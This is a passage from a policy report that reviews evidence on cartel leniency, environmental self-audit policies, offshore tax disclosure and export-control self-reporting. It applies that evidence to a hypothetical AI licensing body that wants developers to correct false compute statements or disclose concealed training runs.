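Another scheme, which the department's Criminal Division opened in August 2024, comes closer to licence fraud. Mondaq's *Whistleblowers Welcomed* lists deceiving federal regulators among the financial crimes the scheme covers. It pays whistleblowers from assets that offenders forfeit, and had made no awards by March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Pays First $1 Million Award Under New Antitrust Whistleblower Program* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has run its own programme since 2011. According to Mondaq,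 the Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion and collected more than $6.3 billion in sanctions through the programme.

### Laboratory cartels

In a laboratory, economists can count the cartels that would go undiscovered in a real market, because they create the market themselves. Participants play firms that set prices to earn real money, and researchers compare groups with a leniency rule to groups with only fines.

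Andres and colleagues review the main earlier experiments:

- Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) had three firms set prices once, with up to ten minutes of open chat beforehand.
- Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) had three firms sell identical products repeatedly. The firms negotiated by entering ranges of acceptable prices.
- Bigoni and colleagues (2012, 2015) had two firms sell slightly different products repeatedly. Each firm entered the lowest price it would accept.

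In all of these experiments, leniency led to fewer cartels, more reports and lower average prices. In the 2012 experiment, cartel incidence was 58.3 percent without leniency and 26.4 percent with it.

Harrington and Chang note that some experiments also found higher prices in the cartels that still formed. Leniency could raise the average price without causing any cartel to charge more. Suppose five weak cartels charge 6 and five strong ones charge 9, for an average of 7.5. If leniency eliminates four of the weak ones, the average rises to 8.5. The cartels that remain would then be the most harmful ones.

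All three groups of researchers had the firms vote on whether to communicate and counted a unanimous yes as a cartel, whatever the firms said or charged afterwards. Andres and colleagues suspect that this exaggerated the effect of leniency. Because a single firm could veto a cartel, a small drop in each firm's willingness to vote yes could prevent many cartels. If three firms each vote yes 90 percent of the time, a cartel forms 73 percent of the time. If each votes yes 80 percent of the time, a cartel forms only 51 percent of the time. In Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment, about the same share of firms wanted a cartel with and without leniency, but groups with leniency were especially likely to fall just short of unanimity.

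Andres and colleagues therefore ran an experiment without a vote, in Potsdam and Berlin in 2019. Each group had three firms and a fourth participant who played the competition authority. From the second round on, the firms could chat freely for 60 seconds before setting prices. The competitive price was 3, and the firms' joint profit was highest at a price of 9. Every round had a 10 percent chance of an inspection, and any firm could trigger one by reporting. The authority then read the chat and decided whether each firm should pay none, half or all of the fine. The authority earned more when its decisions matched those of a cartel lawyer who later read the same material, so firms could chat about harmless topics without automatically risking a fine.

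The study compared 27 groups in which the first firm to report paid nothing with 23 groups that had no leniency. It found no significant effect on cartels, prices or reporting:

| | Bigoni and colleagues (2012) | Andres and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel incidence without leniency | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Cartel incidence with leniency | 26.4% | 34.1% |
| Average price without leniency | 5.35 | 6.70 |
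| Average price with leniency | 4.85 | 6.59 |
| Cartels reported with leniency | 50.7% | 22.7% |

Prices within cartels were also almost the same, at 7.82 with leniency and 7.86 without. Andres and colleagues think that free conversation built enough trust between the firms to cancel out the distrust that leniency is meant to create. But they changed several features at once, so they can't say which one was responsible. The vote alone doesn't explain the earlier results, because Dijkstra and colleagues (2018) kept the vote, allowed open chat afterwards, and found leniency largely ineffective.

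The null result is not conclusive either. Andres and colleagues planned for 24 groups per treatment, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a large effect but only a 50 percent chance of detecting a medium one. Firms reported 10 of 44 cartels with leniency and 4 of 32 without it. That difference could easily be chance, or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

Hinloopen and Onderstal (2014) found in experimental auctions that leniency led participants to report more cartels, but it tended to make cartels more stable.

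Giving larger discounts to those who report earlier may still work well for some offences. Landeo and Spier (2020) studied groups that commit short-lived offences, such as insider trading, and found in theory and experiments that basing discounts on the order in which people reported improved detection and deterrence. People who cooperate only briefly may have less time to build the trust that seems to protect a cartel.

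Laboratory experiments leave out much of what makes confession hard. Participants in the 2019 experiment earned about €32 each for roughly two hours, and nobody risked prison, a lawsuit or their career. Such laboratories recruit mostly students, who may treat a fine as part of a game, while an experienced manager would seek legal advice. Higher stakes could make people more afraid of a partner confessing first, but could also make them choose their partners more carefully. An effect may therefore have the same direction in real firms, but there is little reason to expect it to be the same size.

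These experiments also used a single person to represent each firm, so no board could overrule a worried compliance officer and no employee could report the firm for a reward. A developer that had hidden a training run without involving other firms would face those internal conflicts.

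## What cartel data show

Data on real cartels don't have the artificiality of laboratory experiments, but they cover only the cartels that authorities catch. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* collects published estimates of the share of cartels detected, and most fall between 10 and 33 percent. If an authority catches twice as many cartels after it introduces leniency, it may be better at detecting them, or firms may be forming more of them.

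### Counting discoveries over time

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, avoided this problem by tracking how the number of cartels discovered changes in the years after a leniency programme begins.

A simplified example shows why the timing is informative. Suppose firms form 20 cartels a year, the authority finds 10 percent of existing cartels each year, and no cartel ends in any other way. The number of cartels settles at 200, and the authority finds 20 a year. If leniency doubles the detection rate, the authority finds 40 in the first year. But it is finding cartels faster than firms form them, so fewer remain, and discoveries gradually return to 20 a year. They can settle below 20 only if firms form fewer cartels.

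| What changes | Found per year before | Found in the first year | Found per year eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection doubles | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Detection doubles and firms form only 12 cartels a year | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| Firms form 40 cartels a year | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A sudden jump in cartel discoveries points to better detection, because discoveries would have risen slowly if leniency had merely encouraged more cartels. A later fall below the old level points to deterrence.

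Miller applied his model to every cartel charge that US prosecutors filed between 1985 and 2005, a period that includes the 1993 revision of the American programme. His statistical tests were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. Later accounts of the result agree that discoveries rose after the revision and then fell, but they differ on how far. Marvão (2014), in *Heterogeneous Penalties and Private Information*, reports a fall below the earlier level. Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability and Prosecution*, describe a return to the earlier level, which in the example would be a sign of better detection but not of deterrence.

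Even a fall below the old level could mean that the authority has become worse at finding cartels before they end, since cartels often collapse without anyone noticing. Miller also studied one policy change in one country, which makes it hard to rule out other changes in American enforcement during the 1990s as the cause.

### The two European programmes

The European Union's first leniency programme, from 1996, seems to have been less successful. Brenner (2009) studied EU cartel cases from 1990 to 2003 and, according to Marvão, found no immediate increase in the number of cartels detected. Brenner did find that fines rose and investigations became about a year and a half shorter. The confessions may have helped the European Commission prove its cases without leading it to many new ones.

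A likely reason is that the 1996 programme offered firms too little certainty. In February 2002 the Commission revised it, making immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) examined 127 cartels from Commission decisions between 1996 and 2014. Before the revision, the Commission had received a leniency application before investigating in only 24 percent of the cartels it detected. Afterwards the share nearly tripled. By then firms had also had six years to learn about leniency, but Zhou still found an effect after allowing for economic conditions and firms' previous experience of enforcement.

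The 1993 revision of the American leniency policy also replaced prosecutors' discretion with a guarantee. This is a reason for a licensing body to publish exactly how much it will reduce a developer's penalty for correcting a false statement, even if the reduction is modest.

### How long cartels last

Researchers can also look for signs of deterrence in how long detected cartels lasted. Somewhat counterintuitively, a successful programme should at first make these cartels look longer-lived.

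Suppose half of all cartels are weak and last 4 years, and the other half are strong and last 12. If the authority is equally likely to find either kind, the cartels it catches have lasted 8 years on average. Leniency then makes the weak ones collapse at once, so the authority finds only strong ones and the average rises to 12. Over time the strong ones also break up sooner, after 6 years, and the average falls to 6.

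Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, found this pattern after the 2002 revision, using data on 126 cartels that the Commission had discovered since 1985. De (2010) had found no significant effect on duration, which Zhou attributes to combining short-run and long-run effects in one estimate. But only five of the EU cartels in Zhou's data formed after the revision, so the long-run result depends on American data, which included 40 cartels formed after the US programme changed.

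Borrell and colleagues used a larger set of 243 cases from the European Commission and the Spanish competition authority. For the twelve years before Spain introduced leniency in 2008, cartels that affected only Spain had no leniency programme, while those that affected trade between EU countries did. Changes in the Spanish cases therefore give some idea of what would have happened to the others without one. Cartels that began before a programme and ended under it lasted about 98 percent longer than the comparison cases, and those that began under it lasted about 57 percent less. Average fines also rose, even after leniency discounts.

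Part of this pattern could appear even if leniency had no effect. Cartels running on the day a programme starts tend to be long, because a long cartel is more likely than a short one to be running on any given day. A Spanish cartel that began after 2008 and was in the data by 2018 cannot have lasted more than ten years. A comparison group removes these distortions only if researchers sort its cartels by the same dates. Borrell and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether leniency makes the most harmful cartels, the ones nobody has caught, more stable.

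Results from other countries are mostly similar. Borrell and colleagues cite a Korean study that found cartels lasted longer at first and shorter later, another Korean study that found smaller and mixed long-run effects, and a South African study that found shorter expected lives for cartels formed under leniency. But Harrington and Chang, who reviewed the field in 2015 in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, called the empirical findings "decidedly mixed and tentative". The studies they listed included a cross-country analysis by Dong, Massa and Žaldokas.

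Firms may also respond to leniency by merging, which is a legal substitute for a cartel. Marx and Zhou (2015) reasoned that if leniency makes collusion less profitable, more former cartel members should merge, and they found evidence that this happens. Customers may then gain less than the number of broken cartels suggests, since a merged firm can raise prices without an agreement.

### When confessions crowd out investigations

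To illustrate how large the workload effect in Harrington and Chang's model could be, suppose there are 100 cartels, and the authority hears of 20 percent of them and takes up every case. It wins 80 percent of its cases when it has 20, and each additional case lowers its win rate by 3 percentage points. Before leniency, each cartel's risk of conviction is 0.20 × 0.80, or 16 percent.

Now 15 of the cartels confess. The authority also hears of 17 of the other 85. It has 32 cases in all, so it wins only 44 percent of those without a confession. The risk for a silent cartel falls to 8.8 percent. If a leniency case took only a third of the usual work, the caseload would equal 22 ordinary cases, and the risk would be 14.8 percent.

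Cartels become more common if this loss outweighs the pressure that leniency puts on their members. The loss also weakens the leniency programme itself, because firms confess only if they fear conviction, and they fear it less when the risk is lower.

An authority that cared only about reducing the number of cartels could avoid the problem by turning some applicants away. Harrington and Chang doubt that real authorities do this. They quote a senior Commission official who said the Commission pursued virtually every case it thought it could make. An authority also may not get extra money when it needs it. In the United States, the Antitrust Division's budget tends to grow with the economy, while its caseload tends to grow when the economy weakens.

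The evidence for crowding-out is indirect. In Borrell and colleagues' data, 75 of the 104 Commission cases that fell under a leniency programme began with a leniency application, as did 23 of the 27 Spanish cases. Leniency applications led to all three British cartel cases in 2025 and two of the Commission's three, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. Figures like these would appear if authorities had stopped looking for cartels themselves, but also if a leniency programme worked very well.

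Borrell and colleagues also found weak evidence that investigations take longer under leniency, probably because officials have more evidence to examine. They warn that this may leave less time for other cases. However, Brenner found that investigations were shorter under leniency, and a later study by Vanhaverbeke and Buts found no significant difference in their length between the three versions of the EU programme. A licensing body could reduce the risk of neglecting other cases by reserving some inspectors for developers that have reported nothing.

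### Repeat offenders

If firms were breaking the rules with a plan to confess later, the same firms should apply for leniency repeatedly, and to some extent they do. Marvão counted 89 multiple offenders, or about 17 percent, among 510 cartel members that the Commission fined between 1998 and 2014, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders*. Her 2014 study of EU and US cartels found that the first firm to report was more likely to have offended before.

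This correlation may arise without any planning, because authorities fine repeat offenders more heavily, and in Marvão's model the firm that faces the largest fine has the most reason to report. Suppose two members of a cartel each see a 40 percent chance of conviction if they stay silent, and each will pay 20 in damages and legal costs if it confesses or is convicted. A repeat offender that faces a fine of 100 expects to lose 48 by staying silent, so it confesses and pays only the 20. Its partner, which faces a fine of 25, expects to lose 18 by staying silent, less than the 20 it would pay by confessing, so it has no reason to confess.

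A firm may have several convictions because it belonged to several cartels at once, not because it reoffended after a punishment. Zhou's 2016 study found that when the Commission raided firms in one market, leniency applications rose in other markets where at least one of those firms was also colluding. Of 176 applications from overlapping cartels, 78 came within six months of a raid in another market.

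Researchers would have to show that firms formed new cartels because they expected immunity to establish that leniency encourages repeat offending. The correlation alone cannot show this, and a theoretical paper by Chen and Rey that Marvão cites found no reason to exclude repeat offenders from leniency. The effect of the raids may be more useful for the licensing question. A developer with several concealed runs might confess to the others once inspectors found one. Inspectors who caught a cloud provider helping one developer might also hear from its other customers.

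### Cartels that were already ending

Cartel records show firms confessing much more slowly than theory predicts. Zhou found that 184 of the 338 leniency applications in the European Commission's decisions from 1996 to 2014, or 54 percent, came after the Commission had opened an investigation. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall put the comparable American share at roughly 80 to 90 percent. Members of the same EU cartel applied about 32 weeks apart on average, and an investigation into their own market did not speed them up.

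These figures overstate how often the authority found the cartel without help. If one member reports a cartel before any investigation and three others then apply for smaller reductions, three of the four applications count as late. The share of cartels with at least one early report is more informative, and it rose sharply after 2002.

Early reports can still concern cartels that no longer exist. Zhou and Dennis Gärtner found that firms often apply long after their cartel has collapsed. Such a firm loses less by confessing because it has no future cartel profits to give up. The authority can still punish the other members, and victims can claim compensation, but the confession does not stop any overcharging. By waiting, the firm also gets the full benefit of colluding while it was profitable. The hypothetical developer that waits until its model is finished before correcting its form would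 be in a similar position.

### The fall in applications

Competition authorities report their leniency figures to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) found that leniency applications in its member jurisdictions fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021. A later OECD review, *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights*, extends the series to 2024 for a wider group of jurisdictions that excludes the United States. The table's last column applies each annual change in turn.

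| Year | Change in applications | Level (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 100 |
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

Authorities received 383 leniency applications in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025). The recovery was partial, and applications fell again in 2024, reversing some of it. More recent reports are encouraging but come from the agencies themselves. The Commission's director for cartels has called its volume of applications "healthy", and the Canadian and Singaporean authorities have reported increases. The United States also had a slump, which *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (Klawiter, 2019) called a "serious downturn" in applicants.

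The pandemic explains only part of the decline, because applications had already fallen by a third before 2020. In 2020 travel restrictions cut the number of surprise inspections by 64 percent, and the OECD suggests that firms may have seen less reason to confess while the risk of an investigation was low. This fits the theory that firms confess because they fear detection, but the pandemic disrupted too much else to be a good test of it.

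Applications may have fallen in those earlier years because leniency worked. Authorities imposed some of their largest fines ever between 2016 and 2018, which may have discouraged new cartels and left fewer to report. Or authorities may have come to rely on confessions and stopped looking for cartels themselves, so firms had less to fear. Competition Policy International (2022) notes that investigations on authorities' own initiative declined along with applications. This fits both explanations, because fewer cartels and less effort to find them would each reduce the number of investigations. However, a lasting drop in the number of cartels is hard to reconcile with a 58 percent rise in applications in one year.

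Applications may also decline once a new programme has dealt with the backlog of old cartels. However, the OECD (2022) found that older programmes received more applications than newer ones between 2015 and 2020, though this may be because they belong to larger economies. The OECD also mentions that cartels have become more complex, which makes cooperation more expensive, and that the threat of prison may lead cartel members to hide their agreements better.

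The decline in leniency applications accelerated in several jurisdictions that had recently made private damages claims easier, and lawyers often blame such claims for the decline. But applications fell just as steeply in places where such claims had long been common, including the United States.

The 2004 American statute that limits a leniency recipient's damages provides a rough test of how much damages affect firms' willingness to confess. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared Justice Department records from 1993 to 2010, before and after the change. GAO found little change in the number of firms that applied, but more of the successful applicants reported crimes that the department had not known about. The limit on damages may therefore have made confessions more useful to the department without increasing their number.

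## What data show about firms and taxpayers who confess alone

Polluters, tax evaders and exporters usually have no partner who might confess first and win immunity, so their behaviour is a better guide than a cartel's to what a single AI developer might do. The agencies that run these programmes often publicise how many people come forward, but that number is little evidence of a programme's value unless the confessions include serious violations that the agency would otherwise have missed.

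### Polluters and their paperwork

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 to encourage companies to check their own compliance and report what they find. Its fines have one part that takes back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule and another, called the gravity component, that punishes the violation. A company pays no gravity component if it finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it promptly (within 21 days under the 2000 version) and corrects it, normally within 60 days. If it found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces the gravity component by 75 percent. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

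By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA described use of the policy as widespread. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined what companies disclosed. One EPA newsletter had highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 of them, having failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 of its sites.

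GTE was fairly typical. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with the violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations, but only 17 percent of those the EPA found itself.

A missing report can be serious, for example if it leaves a fire brigade unaware of a store of dangerous chemicals. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines, before any discount for disclosure. The average was $5,674 per violation in the Audit Policy cases, $17,800 in cases the EPA handled itself and $527,236 in cases that went to court. The gap also appears within individual laws. Under the Clean Water Act, for instance, the average was $1,320 for disclosed violations and $12,912 for those in the EPA's administrative cases.

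The comparison has a weakness, because inspectors don't find a random sample of violations. They go where they expect pollution, and unfiled forms may be much more common among the violations that nobody finds. The policy's exclusion for serious harm also gave companies with the worst violations less reason to use it. Even so, companies disclosed few of the violations that the EPA spent most of its effort looking for. An AI licensing body could likewise receive hundreds of corrected compute figures and hardly any reports of omitted runs.

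### Why the confessions were small

The EPA's discount covers only the gravity component, and Pfaff and Sanchirico show how this could explain the pattern. Let x be the share of the full fine F that is gravity, and p the detection probability. A company that reports pays F(1 − x) instead of the expected penalty pF, so reporting is cheaper when

x > 1 − p

The size of the fine doesn't affect whether a company should report. With a one-in-five chance of detection, it should report if the gravity-based part makes up more than 80 percent of the fine.

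GTE had gained only $52,264 by not filing its notices, while the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total fine. On these figures, confessing was worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than about a 2 percent chance of being caught. In five of the seven other cases for which Pfaff and Sanchirico had the figures, the company's gain was also 2 percent of the fine or less. A factory that has put off buying pollution controls may have saved millions, and it would have to give up all of those savings if it confessed.

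This part of the fine is a form of disgorgement. Stafford (2007) explains in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* that the EPA still charges it so that nobody gains by breaking a rule on purpose and confessing later. A licensing body with the same rule would probably hear mostly from developers that had gained little from their false statements.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest other explanations. Private citizens can sue over some illegal emissions but generally cannot sue over a paperwork violation that the company has already corrected and disclosed. Missing forms may also be cheaper to find than leaks. Or companies may report trivial violations to keep inspectors away from serious ones. When Pfaff and Sanchirico asked EPA staff about this last explanation, the answers were inconclusive, and their data cannot show which explanation matters most.

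### Which polluters confess

Very few facilities used the policy. Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities subject to hazardous-waste rules and found that only 325 disclosed a violation of any environmental rule in 2001. The EPA and state regulators inspected about 3 percent of the facilities that year and found violations at roughly a third of those. Inspectors tend to pick suspicious facilities, so the rate elsewhere was probably lower. But even if only one in thirty of the uninspected facilities had a violation, about 20,000 of them would have had something to disclose. Some would not have known, since a facility that never audits itself may not notice a violation.

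Nearly 90 percent of the facilities had gone five years without an inspection, so they had little reason to worry. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, describe similar results from their earlier work, in which facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the EPA had singled them out for closer attention. Other research on the policy found no such link. Inspections may prompt disclosures by alerting managers to problems they had overlooked, as well as by making them worry.

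If fear of detection explains the link, an amnesty cannot replace inspections. A licensing body that cannot find omitted runs would be in much the same position as the EPA was with the facilities it never visited.

### What happens after a confession

Confessing to a minor violation could still be useful if it showed that a company had started to take the rules seriously. Toffel and Short (2008) tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. From a sample of 19,986 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, they matched 688 that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had not disclosed but had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. They compared how often each group accidentally released toxic chemicals, for example when a tank ruptured.

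After disclosing, facilities had about 20 percent fewer accidental releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17 percent less often, although the EPA's official position was that self-auditing did not replace inspections.

The averages hide a difference between facilities with clean records and those with recent violations or enforcement actions:

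| | Clean record | Recent violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accidental releases after disclosure | −23% | −7% (could be chance) |
| Change in inspections after disclosure | −23% | No detectable change |

On this evidence, a confession is a good sign from a facility with a clean record, but not much of a sign either way from one with a history of violations. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker than the evidence for the overall improvement, because a gap in releases this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Confessing may not have caused the improvement, either. New managers who want to clean up a company might both confess and maintain its tanks better, and matching facilities on past records cannot rule this out. The facilities also reported the data on releases themselves.

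Stafford also found that disclosure leads to fewer inspections, but she found a larger benefit for facilities with poor records, the opposite of Toffel and Short's result. She studied hazardous waste and looked only at the following year, while Toffel and Short studied air pollution and followed facilities for up to five years. The results may differ simply because regulators behave differently under the two laws.

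The disagreement matters because a company with a poor record has the most to gain from fewer inspections. In Harrington's model, regulators are stricter with a group of past violators. Stafford's model extends it by letting a facility leave that group if it discloses a violation. Making disclosure cheaper, or more likely to reduce inspections, brings more disclosures from these facilities, but it probably also leads to less spending on pollution control, because disclosing becomes the cheaper way to avoid inspectors. A licensing body could prevent this by announcing that correcting a form would not affect how often it inspected a developer. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose that the EPA try such a rule in a few areas to see whether the trivial disclosures stop.

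### State laws that went further

Many companies thought the Audit Policy offered too little leniency, and some American states offered more. By August 2001, 26 states had passed laws that gave companies immunity for violations they reported themselves, a privilege that kept their audit documents out of court, or both. The extent of the immunity varied by state.

This variation allows a comparison between modest leniency and something closer to a full amnesty. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003. It found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, and states with these laws also carried out fewer inspections. Both pollution and inspections rose under more sweeping immunity.

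Their explanation is that leniency has two opposing effects. It encourages companies to audit themselves, so they notice accidents sooner and clean them up faster. But it also reduces what an accident costs the company, which then spends less on prevention. The effect on auditing seems to have been larger when immunity was limited, and the effect on prevention larger when immunity was sweeping.

This is probably the most direct evidence that a very generous amnesty can increase the conduct it forgives. It is not conclusive, because states chose their own laws. A state where industry was gaining political influence might have adopted sweeping immunity and relaxed other controls around the same time, so pollution would have risen even without the immunity. Guerrero and Innes control for lasting differences between states and for several factors that change over time, but they cannot control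 for every factor that might affect pollution.

Limited immunity may also help with only some false licence statements. In Guerrero and Innes's model, a company learns that it has had an accident only by paying for audits, and the lower penalty has to make those audits worthwhile. A developer that may have miscounted its compute would also have to check, but one that lied already knows its statement is false, so leniency cannot help it discover the error.

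### Hidden bank accounts

Offshore tax evasion is a better match for a concealed training run, because the evader knows about the account and has usually taken trouble to hide it. From 2008 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) made a determined effort to find Americans with undeclared accounts abroad. In *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020) used tax records to estimate that this enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion in total, mostly in tax havens.

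The disclosed accounts averaged $2 million per person, although a few very large ones may explain much of that figure. Reported capital income rose by $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which brought in another $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in annual tax, or roughly $12,000 to $24,000 for each person who disclosed.

The amnesty was only part of the campaign. NBER's *Efforts to Curb Tax Avoidance Offshore Paid Off, to a Degree*, a summary of the research from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes three measures:

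- Lawsuits forced several Swiss banks, including UBS, to hand over information about their American customers.
- The threat of sanctions led Switzerland, Luxembourg, Panama and other havens to agree to share account information when the IRS asked for it.
- The IRS opened several voluntary disclosure programmes, which for a limited time let people declare their accounts without risking criminal penalties.

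The first two measures made detection more likely and the third made confession cheaper. Their separate effects are hard to measure because they overlapped. But Johannesen and colleagues found that most of the people who disclosed did so outside the programmes and never admitted past violations. The amnesty's terms cannot have attracted these people, because they did not use it. They most likely started reporting because they thought the IRS was about to find their accounts.

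Some people who used the programmes might have come forward without them. But protection from prosecution may well have been decisive for people who faced prison. The programmes could also have encouraged evasion, because the IRS opened more than one and evaders may have come to expect another. The number of people who disclosed does not show how many evaders expected this.

Taxpayers who quietly started reporting an account still told the IRS the most important fact, that the account existed. But if a developer quietly started filing accurate forms for new runs, its licensing body would not learn about the omitted run unless somebody asked again for the list of earlier runs.

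Banks were decisive here because they held records that identified their customers, and governments could pressure the banks. Cloud providers and chip suppliers hold similar records. If a licensing body could obtain them, developers with concealed runs would have much more reason to come forward, even without an amnesty. The records would be less useful against a developer that owned its data centre.

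### Did exporters disclose more?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its fast track for minor violations in June 2022 and its tougher line on deliberate silence in April 2023, before it wrote both into its rules in 2024. Three claims about the results have circulated, and they seem to contradict one another:

| Claim | What it counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No material change | All disclosures | Since the change of June 2022, as of the 2023 announcement |
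| Up nearly 30 percent | Significant disclosures | The twelve months after the policies were announced and the twelve months before |
| Up 80 percent | Disclosures of serious violations | Fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2022 |

The first claim comes from the 2023 announcement, which the trade newsletter WTTL reproduced. The second is in WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*, an article on the 2024 rule. The third is in the Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*.

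The first claim is easy to reconcile with the others, because serious violations may be a small share of all disclosures. If 30 out of 300 disclosures are serious and the number of serious ones rises by 80 percent, the total rises by only 24, or 8 percent. The total might not rise at all if companies combine more of their minor violations in single reports.

The gap between 30 and 80 percent is harder to explain. The two figures cover different periods, and when the numbers are small, moving the start date by a few months can change the percentage a lot. The bureau may also have used different definitions of a serious violation. Without the underlying counts, nobody outside the bureau can tell how many more cases an 80 percent increase represents.

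Neither figure isolates the effect of penalising silence. Fiscal 2023 ran from October 2022 to September 2023, so about half of it had passed before the April announcement. The United States also greatly expanded its export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which gave companies more rules they could violate and more reason to check their shipments. Companies' reports about others also rose in fiscal 2023, by 33 percent according to the Volkov Law Group. That would have made silence riskier whatever the penalty.

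But the bureau, unlike the EPA, said openly that it did not want more minor disclosures, made minor ones quick to file, and aimed its incentives at violations that could harm national security. If the reported increases are right, the extra disclosures were the kind it wanted. A licensing body could copy this by letting developers report miscounted compute on a short form, responding quickly, and penalising developers that knew about an omitted run and did not report it.

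### What it costs to confess to bribery

Companies that have bribed foreign officials can now earn a declination, a decision not to prosecute, by reporting themselves, but this spares them only the costs that prosecutors would have imposed. In a 2026 memo, the law firm Steptoe argues that the US Justice Department says too little about the other costs. Citing Stanford Law School's FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of foreign-bribery cases, Steptoe reports that the average publicly disclosed investigation lasts about 39 months and costs nearly $1.6 million a month. That comes to about $62 million before any penalty.

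Steptoe advises companies on whether to disclose, so it has an interest in making the decision look difficult. The figure also covers only investigations whose costs companies made public, and those investigations are probably larger than most. A few very large cases can raise the average, so the typical company may pay much less.

Even so, costs on this scale can outweigh a generous offer. Take a company that faces a $100 million penalty and would get a full declination if it confessed. If only companies that confess had to pay for a $62 million investigation, confessing would be worthwhile only with a detection probability above 62 percent. But a company that prosecutors catch usually has to investigate as well. If that costs the same, staying silent costs p × $162 million on average, and the company should confess once p exceeds

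62 ÷ 162 = about 38 percent

The threshold falls further if the company has already paid for much of the investigation. By the time a board decides whether to report, the company's lawyers may have spent months finding out what happened, and the company cannot recover their fees by staying silent.

The law firm Steptoe considers detection almost certain for false claims against government health programmes, historically much less likely for foreign bribery, and somewhere in between for export controls and sanctions. These are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that the same discount could persuade a hospital to confess but not a company that pays bribes abroad. Steptoe adds that AI is making it easier for regulators and whistleblowers to find old misconduct in financial and trade records, so a company that waits may face a higher risk of detection each year.

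An exporter that confesses can lose its licences, which may disrupt its business more than any fine. It may also have to report before it knows how far the problem goes, and one faulty control can turn out to have caused hundreds of separate violations.

A developer would probably spend less than $62 million to find out how much compute it had used, since most of that information should be in its own logs. Establishing who knew the form was false would take longer and involve more lawyers. But if the licensing body could suspend the developer's right to train models while it investigated, the delay might cost far more than the investigation, and waiving the fine would do little to change the board's mind.

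## Recent export-control and bribery cases compared

Three cases that the US Justice Department resolved in 2026 under its new department-wide policy help show why companies confess and what happens when they do. The department declined to charge Balt and Bosch, but gave Extreme Networks a "near-miss" agreement because it had reported too late.

### Two early declinations

Medical device maker Balt received the first declination on 17 March. According to National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026), an internal investigation had found bribes to a physician at a French hospital to ensure that the hospital bought Balt's devices. Balt reported the bribery, disciplined individuals, ended some business relationships and gave up its gains.

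The policy was a week old at the time, so Balt had almost certainly confessed before it existed. Extreme Networks reported in 2022, and Bosch probably also came forward under earlier terms. These cases therefore indicate how prosecutors treat companies that confess, but not whether the new terms persuade more companies to confess.

Between September 2020 and September 2024, two subsidiaries of Bosch, a German engineering group, mistakenly sold more than $70 million of sensors and software to Huawei without a licence. Huawei is on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. Bosch made the goods outside the United States, but American rules also cover some foreign goods made with American technology.

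The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* attributes Bosch's violation to compliance staff who were not equipped to advise on this rule, and notes that Bosch missed several warnings from other companies. According to Mondaq, one warning mentioned a $300 million penalty against another company for breaking the same rule. Bosch's US export compliance team had only two employees.

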